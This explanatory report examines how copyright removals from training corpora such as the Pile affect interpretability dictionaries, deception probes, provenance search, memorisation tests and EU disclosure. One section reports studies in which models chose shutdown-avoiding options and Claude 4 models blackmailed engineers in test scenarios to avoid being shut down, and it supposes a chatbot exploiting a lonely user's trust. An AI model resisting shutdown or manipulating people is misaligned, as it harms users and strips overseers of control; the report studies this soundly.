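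But the available measurements don't show a serious loss. When Longpre and colleagues tested their models on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the model trained without books scored 1.0 higher than the one trained on everything. Removing several unrelated sources, such as court documents or biomedical papers, raised the score by more than that, so the increase isn't a sign that books hurt performance. Removing general web pages lowered it by 2.9. A model can apparently learn to follow a plot without a large collection of books, though the benchmark doesn't separate questions about lies or hidden motives from the rest.

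In the same study, removing books lowered scores on common-sense questions by 6.5, but removing biomedical papers lowered them by 5.9 and removing code by 5.8. Most of the fall without books therefore has little to do with novels, and interpreting it as a loss of social understanding would exaggerate the effect of books.

A team that wants to detect deceit can write its own examples or buy novels and label them. Its main difficulty is getting enough variety, because the answerability experiment suggests that a probe trained on simple lies might not detect complicated ones. The greater risk is that researchers miss harms they aren't already looking for. Someone browsing a dictionary of features trained on Pile Uncopyrighted might find features for fraud and perjury but none for a character who slowly wins another's trust in order to betray it. If a chatbot began to treat a lonely user that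 way, the researcher might not think to look for it.

### Are models safer without the text?

Some removals make a model behave better. In experiments by Longpre and colleagues, every toxicity filter on the Pile reduced toxic output by a larger percentage than it reduced the model's ability to recognise toxicity. Filtering can also make dangerous knowledge harder to restore. In Rathi and Radford's largest model, removing medical tokens had the same effect on medical text as cutting the training computation by a factor of 7,000. They also cite O'Brien and colleagues, who trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters without text on dangerous subjects. That model was ten times more resistant to being retrained on the missing knowledge than models with the best safeguards added after training, but it was still vulnerable when someone supplied the information in a prompt.

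A similar argument applies to fiction about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a word filter to remove most discussion of AI from a web corpus, including text about villains such as HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The filter removed 9.3% of the text. They trained one 6.9-billion-parameter model on the remaining text and another on the full corpus, then asked each which of two options an AI assistant would choose in thousands of difficult situations. One option was always harmful but useful to the AI, such as avoiding shutdown. The model trained on the full corpus chose it 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained on the filtered corpus.

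Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. When synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs made up about 1% of the training text, the rate fell to 9%, even though all the documents about badly behaved AIs were still there. On questions with no matching synthetic documents, it fell from 40% to 6%. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the synthetic documents show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it. They think the filtered model probably learned little about such choices, because its training text contained very few examples of an AI facing one.

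Tice and colleagues' results after further training resemble those for toxicity. They also trained a model on extra documents about misbehaving AIs, and at first it chose the harmful option slightly more often than the unfiltered model. After both models had the same chatbot training, the one trained on extra documents chose the harmful option less often than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that the extra examples may have made the behaviour easier for later training to correct. They caution that their questions are simple two-way choices and that they had the resources to train each model only once.

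Anthropic has taken the same approach with its own models. In invented test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the models most likely learned from science fiction to expect AIs to behave this way. They added stories about AIs that behave well and documents about the principles Claude should follow, and the blackmail rate in one experiment fell from 65% to 19%. They didn't test their explanation by removing science fiction from the training data.

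Copyright removals are a poor way to get these benefits, because they select books by who owns the rights and would remove stories about admirable robots along with stories about murderous ones. They would also leave in most of the material that Tice and colleagues filtered out, because it came from web pages. A model that chooses harmful actions less often may still make harmful choices that are hard to detect. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could train the same deception probe on the models trained with and without filtering to see whether the safer model is also harder to monitor.

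## Can outside auditors still trace a model's behaviour to its training text?

Probes and dictionaries can show what a model represents, but not where the model learned it. If a chatbot threatens a user in an oddly polished sentence, an auditor has to search the training text to find out whether the sentence came from a novel, a court record or neither. Copyright disputes have made that text harder to obtain, even for models whose developers meant to share everything.

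### Searching trillions of tokens

Scanning a whole corpus for each query would take far too long, so search engines sort the text beforehand. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. The string "aabaca", for example, has six positions, and the texts that start at them sort as "a", "aabaca", "abaca", "aca", "baca" and "ca". The four that begin with "a" are next to each other, so the engine can count the letter by finding the first and last of them. It counts phrases of any length the same way, and doubling the corpus adds only about one step to the search.

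Liu and colleagues indexed 5 trillion tokens from four corpora, including the Pile and C4. Their engine counts a phrase in under 20 milliseconds on average in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the largest for which they report speeds. The index uses 7 bytes per token, about three and a half times as much space as the text. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compressed it to 44% of the size of the text, but searches can take several seconds. They indexed 46 TB of text, including the Pile, in 50 days on one machine. Computing power is therefore no longer the main obstacle to this kind of audit.

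OLMoTrace, a tool from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), searches for the sources of a model's whole answer, so the auditor doesn't have to choose a phrase. It works with Ai2's OLMo models. For the largest of them, it searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of training text, in 3.2 billion documents. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find the longest passages of the answer that occur word for word in the training text. A passage can't run past the end of a sentence or line.
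2. Keep the passages that are least likely to match by chance.
3. Retrieve up to ten training documents that contain each passage.
4. Merge overlapping passages, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how closely their words match the user's question and the model's answer.

The first step is fast because the index is sorted alphabetically. For each token in the answer, OLMoTrace finds where the text from that token onward would fall in the index. The training text with the longest match must be directly before or after that place, so one search per token is enough.

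For the second step, it multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each passage $s$:

$$\text{score}(s) = \prod_{t \in s} P(t)$$

Here $P(t)$ is the share of all training tokens that are token $t$. Long passages with rare words get the lowest scores. OLMoTrace keeps one passage for every 20 tokens of the answer, or 23 for an average answer of 458 tokens. The first three steps take 4.46 seconds on average. In one example, an OLMo model wrote a Tolkien-style story, and OLMoTrace matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about hobbits.

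### What a match doesn't show

A match doesn't show that the document caused the output, as Liu and colleagues warn. The hobbit phrase could equally have come from another document or from the model's general knowledge of the genre. Influence functions come closer to measuring causes. They use a model's gradients to estimate how much each training example contributed to an output, but they need too much computation to run on trillions of tokens.

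Short matches prove very little, because new writing often overlaps with old writing. In the infini-gram study, Liu and colleagues compared held-out documents from the Pile with its training text, after removing training documents that overlapped heavily with them. For the median token in the held-out documents, the preceding six tokens also appeared in the same order in the training text.

Small changes can also hide a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code in which the researchers had renamed the variables and functions. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on pieces of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a new name. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 points lower on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results. Each new name breaks a long match into short ones that many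 documents share.

Verbatim search is even less suited to tracing concepts. If a chatbot slowly wins a lonely user's trust to exploit it, it may not repeat any sentence from the stories where it learned the pattern. An auditor could search for phrases typical of such stories, but this would show at most that the training text contained similar material.

### What is left of the Pile?

The Eye, the website that first hosted the Pile, no longer offers it. In *No longer downloadable (and solution!)*, monology posted a full backup. Later, after concluding that The Eye had removed the corpus over copyright, monology posted Pile Uncopyrighted "to avoid the same fate".

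The full text has survived in less convenient forms. EleutherAI stored Pythia's training text as a stream of token numbers, which anyone with the right tokenizer can turn back into words. In early 2025, its *pile-standard-pythia-preshuffled* dataset, about 600 GB in size, was still on Hugging Face. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, has a copy of Pythia's documentation from about the same time. The documentation describes a tool for viewing the exact text used at each training step. *Pythia*, the paper that introduced the models, explains that EleutherAI also released 154 checkpoints of each one. An auditor can therefore check whether a behaviour appeared before or after training reached a particular passage, which is impossible for almost all commercial models.

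The infini-gram search service is easier to use. In mid-2026, Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* still listed the Pile's training set, which has 383 billion tokens. Users can count a phrase, count how often two phrases occur within 100 tokens of each other, or retrieve the surrounding text. Infini-gram's *Python Package* offers the whole index for download, for a transfer fee of about $250. The Pile is still searchable, but this depends on a few hosts, and a complaint like the one that led The Eye to remove Books3 could end that access.

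Many researchers will use the filtered copy anyway because it is the easiest version for them to get. The University of Washington put the full Pile on one of its computing clusters in October 2023, but chose Pile Uncopyrighted for a newer cluster in September 2025. Its instructions for using the Pile cover both versions on one page and list the same paper to cite for both, so the two are easy to confuse.

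An auditor who counts a concept in the filtered copy will underestimate how often it occurred in Pythia's training text. With $q$ again as the removed share of the corpus, and $a$ and $b$ as the concept's rates in the removed and remaining text, the two counts are related by

$$\frac{\text{count in the full corpus}}{\text{count in the filtered copy}} = 1 + \frac{q}{1-q} \cdot \frac{a}{b}$$

For Pile Uncopyrighted, $q$ is about 0.25. The true count is then 1.3 times the filtered count for a concept that is equally common in the removed and kept text, 4.3 times for one that is ten times as common in the removed text, and 34 times for one that is a hundred times as common. If a concept occurs only in the removed text, the filtered count is zero, and no correction can recover the true count.

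Such an error could reverse an auditor's conclusion. In the earlier study of linear representations, factual relations in GPT-J became nearly linear once their pairs co-occurred about 2,000 times in the Pile. An auditor who found 600 co-occurrences in the filtered copy might conclude that the relation was too rare to be linear. But if the pairs were ten times as common in the removed text, the true count would be about 2,600, above the threshold.

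Even open documentation can be wrong about which text a model learned from. EleutherAI trained one set of Pythia models on the standard Pile and another on a version without duplicates. The blog post *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* describes a check of which version a model had learned from, made by restarting training from a published checkpoint and comparing the resulting weights with EleutherAI's. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model supposedly trained without duplicates, training on the standard Pile produced slightly but consistently closer weights. For a 70-million-parameter model, the version without duplicates produced the closer weights, as the documentation would predict. The post's author calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive". Nobody could have run this check with the filtered copy alone.

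### Corpora that developers can lawfully publish

The Common Pile, the training text of EleutherAI's Comma models, avoids most of these problems. An auditor can lawfully download it, index it and share it with others who want to check the result. If an exact search for a sentence finds nothing, the auditor can be fairly confident that the pretraining corpus did not contain it in that form.

However, such a corpus differs from the ones used to train most models people use. Code makes up more than half of the Common Pile's 8 TB, according to Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons*, although EleutherAI used a different mixture to train Comma. An audit of Comma can reveal a lot about that model but little about what a commercial model learned from modern novels.

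Ai2 publishes OLMo's training text, but about 94% of it comes from a single collection of web pages, most of which are probably under copyright, so publishing it carries more legal risk than publishing the Common Pile. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace could make copyrighted, personal or toxic material in the corpus easier to find.

### Looking for books inside the model

If the corpus is secret but the model's weights are public, an auditor with a copy of a book can test whether the model has memorised it. Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, did this with books from Books3 and 13 models. They used probabilistic extraction, which measures how likely a model is to continue the opening of a passage with the book's exact words. If the continuation has $n$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_n$, the probability is

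$$p = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{opening}, x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

A model that gives each correct token a probability of 99% will reproduce a 50-token continuation about 61% of the time. At 50% per token, the chance is less than one in 100 trillion. A high $p$ for a long, distinctive passage is therefore very hard to explain unless the model learned the passage from somewhere.

Cooper and colleagues found that the largest models had not memorised most books, either wholly or in part. However, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books almost entirely, including *Harry Potter* and *1984*. The extent of memorisation varied by model and by book.

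A successful extraction is strong evidence that the text was in the training data, but not that it came from Books3, since websites also quote and republish famous books. A failed extraction is only weak evidence that the text was absent. Meta is known to have trained this generation of Llama on Books3, so many of the books the model can't reproduce were in its training data. The method is least useful for obscure books, which also have few substitutes on the web.

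### Recognition tests on paywalled books

Extraction of this kind needs the probability of each token, which companies often don't reveal for their closed models. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, used a multiple-choice test instead. They took 13,962 paragraphs from 34 books by O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher founded by one of the three researchers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote three paraphrases of each paragraph, and the model under test had to pick the original. They repeated each question with all 24 orderings of the four options, so that a preference for the first or last option would not affect the result.

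A model might pick the original only because machine paraphrases look different from human writing. To allow for this, Rosenblat and colleagues compared books published before the model's training cutoff with books published after it, which the model can't have trained on. Their main measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen older book gets a higher average score than a randomly chosen newer one. A value of 50% means the scores don't separate the two groups.

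| Model | AUROC, paywalled text | AUROC, free previews | Originals picked in newer books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54% | 64% | 31% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 56% | 55% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 64% | 78% |

Rosenblat and colleagues conclude that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4o on paywalled O'Reilly books. They suggest that the pirate library LibGen may have been the source, since it has all the books they tested. But they note that some excerpts could have entered the training data through users' queries.

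The main objection is that older and newer books differ in more than whether a model could have trained on them. Technical vocabulary changes quickly, and a model may find the original easier to pick when the subject is familiar. GPT-4o Mini is supposed to control for this, because it has the same training cutoff as GPT-4o but scored close to chance. The control is imperfect because a smaller model remembers less text, as Rosenblat and colleagues acknowledge, and may also be worse at using the clues that come with a publication date.

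Comparing free previews with paywalled text from the same books also helps rule out publication date as the explanation, since both have the same dates. If dates explained everything, GPT-4o should have scored about as well on the previews as on the paywalled text. However, the previews supplied only about a fifth as many paragraphs, which makes each book's average noisier and tends to push the AUROC towards 50%. Rosenblat and colleagues add that the previews are more formulaic and may be harder to remember.

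The sample is also small. Only 18% of the paragraphs used to test GPT-4o came from newer books, presumably a handful of titles, and the confidence intervals for the book-level scores are wide. Comparing GPT-4o with a copy trained without the books would settle the question, but nobody outside OpenAI has such a copy. The test will also get harder as models improve. GPT-4o already picked the original 78% of the time in books it had never trained on, and once that figure passes about 96%, the difference for individual paragraphs could become undetectable.

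Both methods need a specific text to test, so neither can show which concepts are missing from a training corpus. Auditors can estimate word frequencies from a model's internals without having the text, but these estimates are too imprecise to detect most removals.

### What must developers disclose in the European Union?

For the public summary of training data that the EU's AI Act requires, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the minimum. The summary must cover every stage of training and all types of data, whether or not the data is under copyright. It must also describe steps taken to comply with copyright law and remove illegal content. The level of detail is well below what an auditor would need:

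| Information | What the template requires |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three very broad ranges, for all sources together |
| Mix of sources | No exact figures |
| Scraped websites | The top 10% of domains by amount of content; less for small companies |
| Large public datasets | Their names |
| Commercially licensed data | Limited information |
| Other private datasets | Names only if already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
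| Individual works | Nothing |

For websites that are not on the list, the Commission recommends that developers answer questions from rights holders, but this is voluntary.

Developers were slow to comply after the duty took effect in August 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found only five summaries by January 12, 2026. OpenAI and Google had published brief descriptions of their training data with new models, but Open Future judged these descriptions far less detailed than required in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*.

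More summaries appeared as the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, counted 39 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and judged that another 20 models should have had one. It gave most of the summaries it graded a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Some developers published one document for a family of models, even where the models differed significantly. AIAL found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax.

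No developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template explicitly requires this. Most developers named Common Crawl as a source but didn't give the version, so an auditor can't look up which pages were in the version they used. AIAL also found that developers rarely explain what they do when a public dataset they use is taken down, as happened with Books3.

An auditor could not infer a missing concept from one of these summaries. The template does not require the size of the removal or the concept's concentration in the removed text, both of which are needed to calculate a retention ratio. Even a complete summary would give only indirect clues. For example, if the list of domains contained no newspapers, the model may still have learned from professional journalism, because other websites republish newspaper articles, as the opt-out experiment showed.

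The most useful entry would be the exact name and version of a public dataset, because an auditor could then search it directly. A vague name like "the Pile" is much less helpful because it could mean the full corpus or the filtered copy.

### Why legal risk discourages disclosure

The Commission says the summaries should help rights holders enforce their rights and help researchers study the risks of training data. These aims conflict in practice because a detailed list of sources could become evidence in a lawsuit. AIAL found that none of the summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in current AI lawsuits. For example, Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, but AIAL found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary.

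This doesn't prove that lawsuits caused the omissions, since companies also want to keep their data choices from competitors. But researchers at some companies have told EleutherAI that lawsuits are the specific reason they can't release their work on training data. A developer that publishes its whole corpus, as Ai2 does, gives auditors the best evidence, but potential plaintiffs can use it too.

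Regulators can ask for information that companies won't publish. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on August 24, 2026. Outside auditors won't necessarily see the answers. When the AI Office checks a training summary, it does not verify whether the developer used particular works.

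## How can a blind spot be measured and reduced?

Pythia has most of what is needed to test the effect of legal filtering directly. EleutherAI published the weights and the pretraining text, which included Books3, and anyone can download Pile Uncopyrighted, the filtered copy. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* describes Pythia-160M dictionaries trained on the filtered copy, but nobody appears to have trained matching dictionaries on the full Pile, which the comparison also requires.

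### A test that isolates the removal

The cheaper version of the test leaves the model alone and changes only the text used to train the dictionaries:

1. Choose a model that learned from the contested text, such as Pythia-160M, and keep its weights fixed.
2. Count candidate concepts inside and outside the five contested parts. Before training anything, publish a list that pairs each concept concentrated in those parts with an evenly spread concept of the same overall frequency.
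3. Train several dictionaries on the full Pile and the same number on Pile Uncopyrighted, with identical settings.
4. Use labelled passages that no dictionary was trained on to find which concepts have a feature in each dictionary.
5. Measure the reconstruction error separately on new passages from modern novels, subtitles, old novels, web pages and code.

For step 4, a team could adapt a measure from Gerasimov and colleagues, who scored each feature by the share of other training runs in which it reappeared. Here the score belongs to a concept $c$. With $K$ dictionaries in each group,

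$$\hat{p}_c = \frac{\text{number of dictionaries with a feature for } c}{K}, \qquad \Delta_c = \hat{p}_c^{\text{ full}} - \hat{p}_c^{\text{ filtered}}$$

The effect of the removal is the average $\Delta_c$ for the concentrated concepts minus the average for their evenly spread partners. Subtracting the partners' average cancels any general difference in quality between the two groups of dictionaries. The same subtraction works for reconstruction error, with web pages in place of the partner concepts.

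Each control rules out a different explanation for a missing feature:

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| One fixed model | The two groups of dictionaries read different models |
| Equal numbers of training tokens | One group had less text to learn from |
| Equal numbers of features, in total and active per token | One group had more room |
| Several random seeds | The feature is missing by chance |
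| A concept list published in advance | The team picked concepts after seeing the gaps |
| A third group trained without code, court opinions and research preprints | Removing any large, distinctive part does the same damage |
| A probe on the raw activations | The model doesn't represent the concept clearly enough for a linear tool |

Equal token counts matter because Ghosh and colleagues found that individual features keep changing long after reconstruction has settled. They also proved that, as the data grows, a dictionary trained on a random sample of activations ends up with the same features as one trained on all of them. The proof assumes, among other things, that both dictionaries learn from the same mix of text. Removing books breaks that assumption, so more training shouldn't close the gap. A team could check this by running the test at two token counts. If the gap shrinks when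 both groups get more tokens, a shortage of data probably caused part of it.

Paulo and Belrose found that even dictionaries trained on identical text with different random seeds share only some of their features, so some differences between full-Pile and filtered dictionaries will be due to chance. Suppose that concepts of a certain kind have a feature in 80% of the full-Pile dictionaries and 40% of the filtered ones, and that the team trains five of each. For a single concept, the difference of 40 points has a standard error of about 28 points, so it could easily be chance. If the team averages the difference over 200 such concepts, the standard error falls to about 2 points, or somewhat more if the concepts tend to gain or lose features together. The test would therefore need far fewer dictionaries to show harm to a group of concepts than to show harm to any one of them.

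Dictionary size could also spoil the result. With 16,384 features, a common choice for Pythia, neither group would have features for most book concepts, and the test would find no difference simply because the dictionaries were too small. By the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary needs about a million alive features to include a concept that occurs once per million tokens. At that size, the test should focus on concepts that occur between one and three times per million tokens in the full Pile and are ten times as common in the removed parts as elsewhere.

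In a large dictionary, a feature can match a concept by chance. Suppose the team tests each feature on 20 passages, half of which contain the concept, and every feature switches on or off at random. The chance that one feature gets all 20 right is about one in a million, so a dictionary with a million features would probably contain at least one perfect match. Real features are not random, but the team should still choose the best feature on one set of passages and score it on another. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues treats a description supported only by selected activating passages as weak evidence. Stronger evidence includes tests on passages that resemble the concept but lack it. For deceit, those might be scenes in which a character is honestly mistaken.

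Training on the full Pile also poses a legal problem, because it means copying the pirated text in Books3. A cautious team could instead add lawfully obtained modern novels to Pile Uncopyrighted, and use the same amount of extra web text as a control. The novels don't have to be in Pythia's training data, because the question is whether text of that kind reveals features for concepts the model already has.

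### Retraining the model as well

The simpler test cannot show whether a model trained without the books would have learned the concepts. To find out, a team would train one model on the full Pile and another on Pile Uncopyrighted, then train a dictionary for each model on each corpus. If, for both models, a concept has a feature only when the dictionary's training text includes the books, the gap comes from the dictionary. If the filtered model has no feature for the concept even when the dictionary's training text includes the books, and a probe also fails to detect it, the model probably never learned the concept.

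Retraining makes the comparison harder in two ways. Separately trained models arrange their activations differently, so the team has to compare features by the passages that activate them rather than by their directions. The filtered corpus is also a quarter shorter. The team can repeat it more often to keep the token count equal, which trains the model more on the remaining text, or make a single pass, which trains the model on fewer tokens. A careful team would train models both ways, using more than one seed for each.

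The Comma models from EleutherAI would work well as the filtered models in a larger experiment, because their training data and code are public. The comparison model would be trained on the same mixture plus modern books, which EleutherAI could not easily share.

### Can a model write the missing text?

A team that can't obtain the right text could train a dictionary on text generated by the model itself. Cho and colleagues call such dictionaries FaithfulSAEs. They gave each model only the token that marks the start of a text, had it generate around 100 million tokens, and trained a dictionary on the result. They reasoned that outside text may contain material the model handles poorly, which could produce features that reflect the text instead of the model.

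Cho and colleagues counted these spurious features by running random sequences of tokens through each model and looking for features that were active more than 10% of the time. FaithfulSAEs had fewer of them than dictionaries trained on Pile Uncopyrighted or FineWeb in five of seven models. Such features made up less than 0.6% of every dictionary in the comparison. In Llama 3.2 3B, the FaithfulSAE had about 35 out of 18,432 features, compared with 54 for the dictionary trained on Pile Uncopyrighted. The two exceptions were Pythia models. Cho and colleagues think this is because Pythia was trained on the Pile, so the outside text already suited it.

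FaithfulSAEs, which are trained on self-written text, were less stable than dictionaries trained on web text. Two FaithfulSAEs trained with different seeds shared fewer features than two dictionaries trained on Pile Uncopyrighted in all five models tested, and fewer than two trained on FineWeb in four of the five. A simple classifier worked best on activations reconstructed by FaithfulSAEs in 12 of 18 comparisons, but in 11 of those 12 the margin was less than a percentage point. Self-written text seems to be a workable substitute for web text, without a clear advantage.

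Cho and colleagues didn't test whether this method could recover concepts from books. In principle it could, because a model that learned from Books3 can write passages that resemble novels. But giving the model only a start token is a poor way to get them. By the Pile's training weights and average document lengths, only about one Books3 book begins for every 190 pages from its main web collection. If a model has learned what usually follows the start token, it will nearly always begin something other than a book. A sample of a few hundred tokens is also far too short for the greater length of books to make up for how rarely they begin.

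Prompting the model with chapter headings or opening lines should work better. The most encouraging evidence is an informal experiment by Anthropic, in which adding synthetic text about biological weapons gave the dictionary narrower features for that subject. The approach is limited because a model may recognise something it can't write. Pythia-70M might respond to a veiled threat in a real novel but be unable to write a coherent scene that contains one.

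Self-written text also carries some copyright risk, because models sometimes repeat their training text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) measured how much of several open models' output was copied word for word. The share ranged from 0.16% for a small GPT-Neo model to 0.58% for a version of Pythia 1.4B. At a rate of 0.5%, 100 million tokens of self-written text would contain about 500,000 copied tokens, though prompts that imitate novels could give a different rate.

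The risk depends heavily on the model. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from just the opening words, according to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. The Apertus developers deliberately reduced memorisation by leaving selected tokens out of the training loss. *Apertus* reports that even after training on passages from old books up to 128 times, the models reproduced them no better than unseen passages. A team working with Pythia could use the Pile's public index to find long exact matches in the self-written text and delete them.

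### Specialised dictionaries

When the right text exists but is scarce, a researcher can find more of it and train a dictionary on it. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) starts with a general dictionary and a few examples of the subject. A search program retrieves the passages in the pretraining corpus that are closest in meaning to the examples, and training then continues on those passages alone. For physics, the researchers used 9,200 tokens of examples to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of web text. The resulting dictionary covered more of the rare physics terms than one trained further on the whole corpus.

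They also changed the loss so that rare cases count for more. If $\mathcal{L}_j$ is the ordinary loss on example $j$ out of $N$, the tilted loss is

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\,\mathcal{L}_j}\right)$$

The tilted loss is close to the ordinary average when $t$ is near zero and approaches the largest single loss as $t$ grows. If nine examples have a loss of 1 and the tenth has a loss of 5, the average is 1.4, but the tilted loss at $t = 10$ is about 4.8. Reducing the tilted loss therefore depends mostly on improving the one example that the dictionary rebuilds badly. Dictionaries trained this way captured even more of the rare terms, but their features were broader and gave less precise control.

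Muhamed and colleagues studied a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses using biographies of only male professors and female nurses. They switched off the dictionary features that represented gender. With a general dictionary, this raised accuracy for the group it classified least accurately, such as male nurses, from 24.4% to 76.0%. With a specialised dictionary, accuracy rose to 88.5%. The difference nearly disappeared when they then retrained the classifier, with scores of 89.0% and 89.5%. They also cut the general dictionary to an eighth of its size to imitate one with missing features. Accuracy for the same group was 48.6% with this smaller dictionary, and specialised training raised this to 78.8%.

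This method helps with concepts that are rare in the available text, but it does little for concepts that legal filtering has removed, because the search can only find passages that are still in the corpus. A researcher who used a few scenes of betrayal to search Pile Uncopyrighted would get old novels and court opinions.

Specialising can also damage the rest of the dictionary. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, keep the old dictionary unchanged and train a small second one on its errors. If $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the old dictionary's reconstruction of an activation $\mathbf{x}$, the second one learns to predict the remainder, $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and the two outputs are added together. They tried this on chemistry, Russian text and United Nations debates. For a Qwen2.5 model and the UN debates, these are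 the shares of variance that each approach explained:

| Approach | General web text | UN debates |
|---|---|---|
| Old dictionary alone | 71.9% | 69.3% |
| Second dictionary with 1,024 features | 71.9% | 77.4% |
| 1,024 new features added to the old dictionary | 71.6% | 77.4% |
| Retraining the whole dictionary on the debates | 51.5% | 85.0% |

Retraining everything made the dictionary much worse on ordinary text. The second dictionary avoided that problem, but simply adding new features did too, and scored almost the same. The method also improved a public Llama Scope dictionary on all three subjects, so other researchers could extend the dictionaries they already use. These gains are in reconstruction, and are little evidence of whether any particular concept gained a clear feature.

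O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries only on medical text, about 50 million tokens, without using a general dictionary. Their dictionaries explained 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same size. More than 90% of their examples were multiple-choice questions from a single collection, so part of the gain may come from learning the exam format.

Modern fiction would require a manageable amount of text. The physics dictionary used about as many tokens as 100 average books in Books3, and the medical dictionaries used up to 370 books' worth. Koriagin and colleagues used a billion tokens per subject, or about 7,300 books. The estimate of 100 books is probably too low, because whole novels would be less concentrated than passages selected by a search program.

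### Lawful access to the books

A university in the European Union probably has the firmest legal basis for using recent novels, because the 2019 Copyright Directive includes an exception for research. The exception also lets the university store its copies securely so that others can verify the results. The directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns, trends and correlations. A dictionary is a list of patterns in how a model processes text, so it fits that definition at least as well as a chatbot does, though no court appears to have ruled on a dictionary. The exception requires lawful access, which probably rules out pirated copies such as those in Books3, and it doesn't allow the university to publish the books afterwards.

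Researchers can also run their programs on texts inside a library's own systems. HathiTrust, a partnership of mostly American libraries, lets approved researchers analyse copyrighted scans in a closed computing environment and checks what they take out. The environment is better suited to counting words than to running a language model over thousands of books. It is also unclear whether a library would let researchers export a dictionary or the activations used to train it, since activations can sometimes be turned back into text. The National Library of Norway has shown that large-scale training on restricted books is possible when rights holders consent.

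Permission from the copyright owner gives the most certainty, but the owner sets the terms. Rosenblat and colleagues could test OpenAI's models on 34 copyrighted books because one of the researchers had founded the publisher. The Norwegian team had to agree not to release the models it trained on restricted books, and a licence could also forbid releasing a dictionary.

Buying print books is simpler, since a US judge in the Anthropic case treated scanning purchased copies for training as fair use. Training a dictionary looks easier to defend than training a chatbot, because a dictionary can't write anything that competes with a novel. But this argument rests on one trial court's ruling, and other judges may disagree. The licences and copy protection on e-books also often restrict this kind of use.

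A team that has lawfully trained a dictionary may want to release it while keeping the books private. The legal question is whether the dictionary's numbers count as a copy of the books. Courts have only begun to consider this question for models. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe two conflicting decisions. A Munich court held in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, while a London court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion contained no copy of its training pictures. US courts haven't yet decided the question, although the US Copyright Office considers anything contained in a model's weights to be a fixed copy.

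Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find a copy only where someone can extract the work without much difficulty. Lemley has represented AI companies, including Meta and Anthropic, but the prediction doesn't obviously favour them, since some books are easy to extract from some models. By that standard, a dictionary is low-risk because it holds directions in a model's activation space and produces no text. Any sentences would have to come from the model.

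The example passages published with a dictionary are a more obvious problem. Feature browsers such as Neuronpedia show excerpts from the labelling corpus, which for a dictionary of modern fiction would come from novels. Short quotations may be lawful, but a site with millions of features could display a large part of a book in pieces. To avoid this, a team could choose the features using the novels, then display examples from old books or passages written for the purpose. Those examples might misrepresent the feature, so the team should also publish how well each label predicted activations on the hidden text.

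### What should a dictionary's documentation record?

Most of the uncertainty about existing dictionaries comes from missing records. Dataset makers already use datasheets, which are standard sets of questions about a dataset's purpose, construction and contents. Bandy and Vincent used one for their audit of BookCorpus, years after its release. For feature labels, van der Ben and colleagues propose a short checklist covering the corpus, the selection of passages, the number of random draws, the model that wrote the labels, and at least one measure of stability. They suggest treating scores with caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5, or if the overlap between the top features from two draws is less than twice what chance would predict.

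Datasheets already ask about cleaning, including whether anyone removed items from the dataset, but the checklist for labels doesn't. A fuller record for a dictionary, with the legal reason for any removal, could look like this:

| Subject | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, layer, and any rescaling of activations or feature directions |
| Dictionary corpus | Name, address, version, number of tokens and mix of sources |
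| Removed text | Which parts are gone, their share of the tokens, the legal reason and the date |
| Pretraining corpus | Known differences from the dictionary corpus, or a statement that they are unknown |
| Training | Number of features, sparsity rule, seeds, and the sample used to count alive features |
| Reconstruction | Error on each kind of text, including kinds that the corpus lacks |
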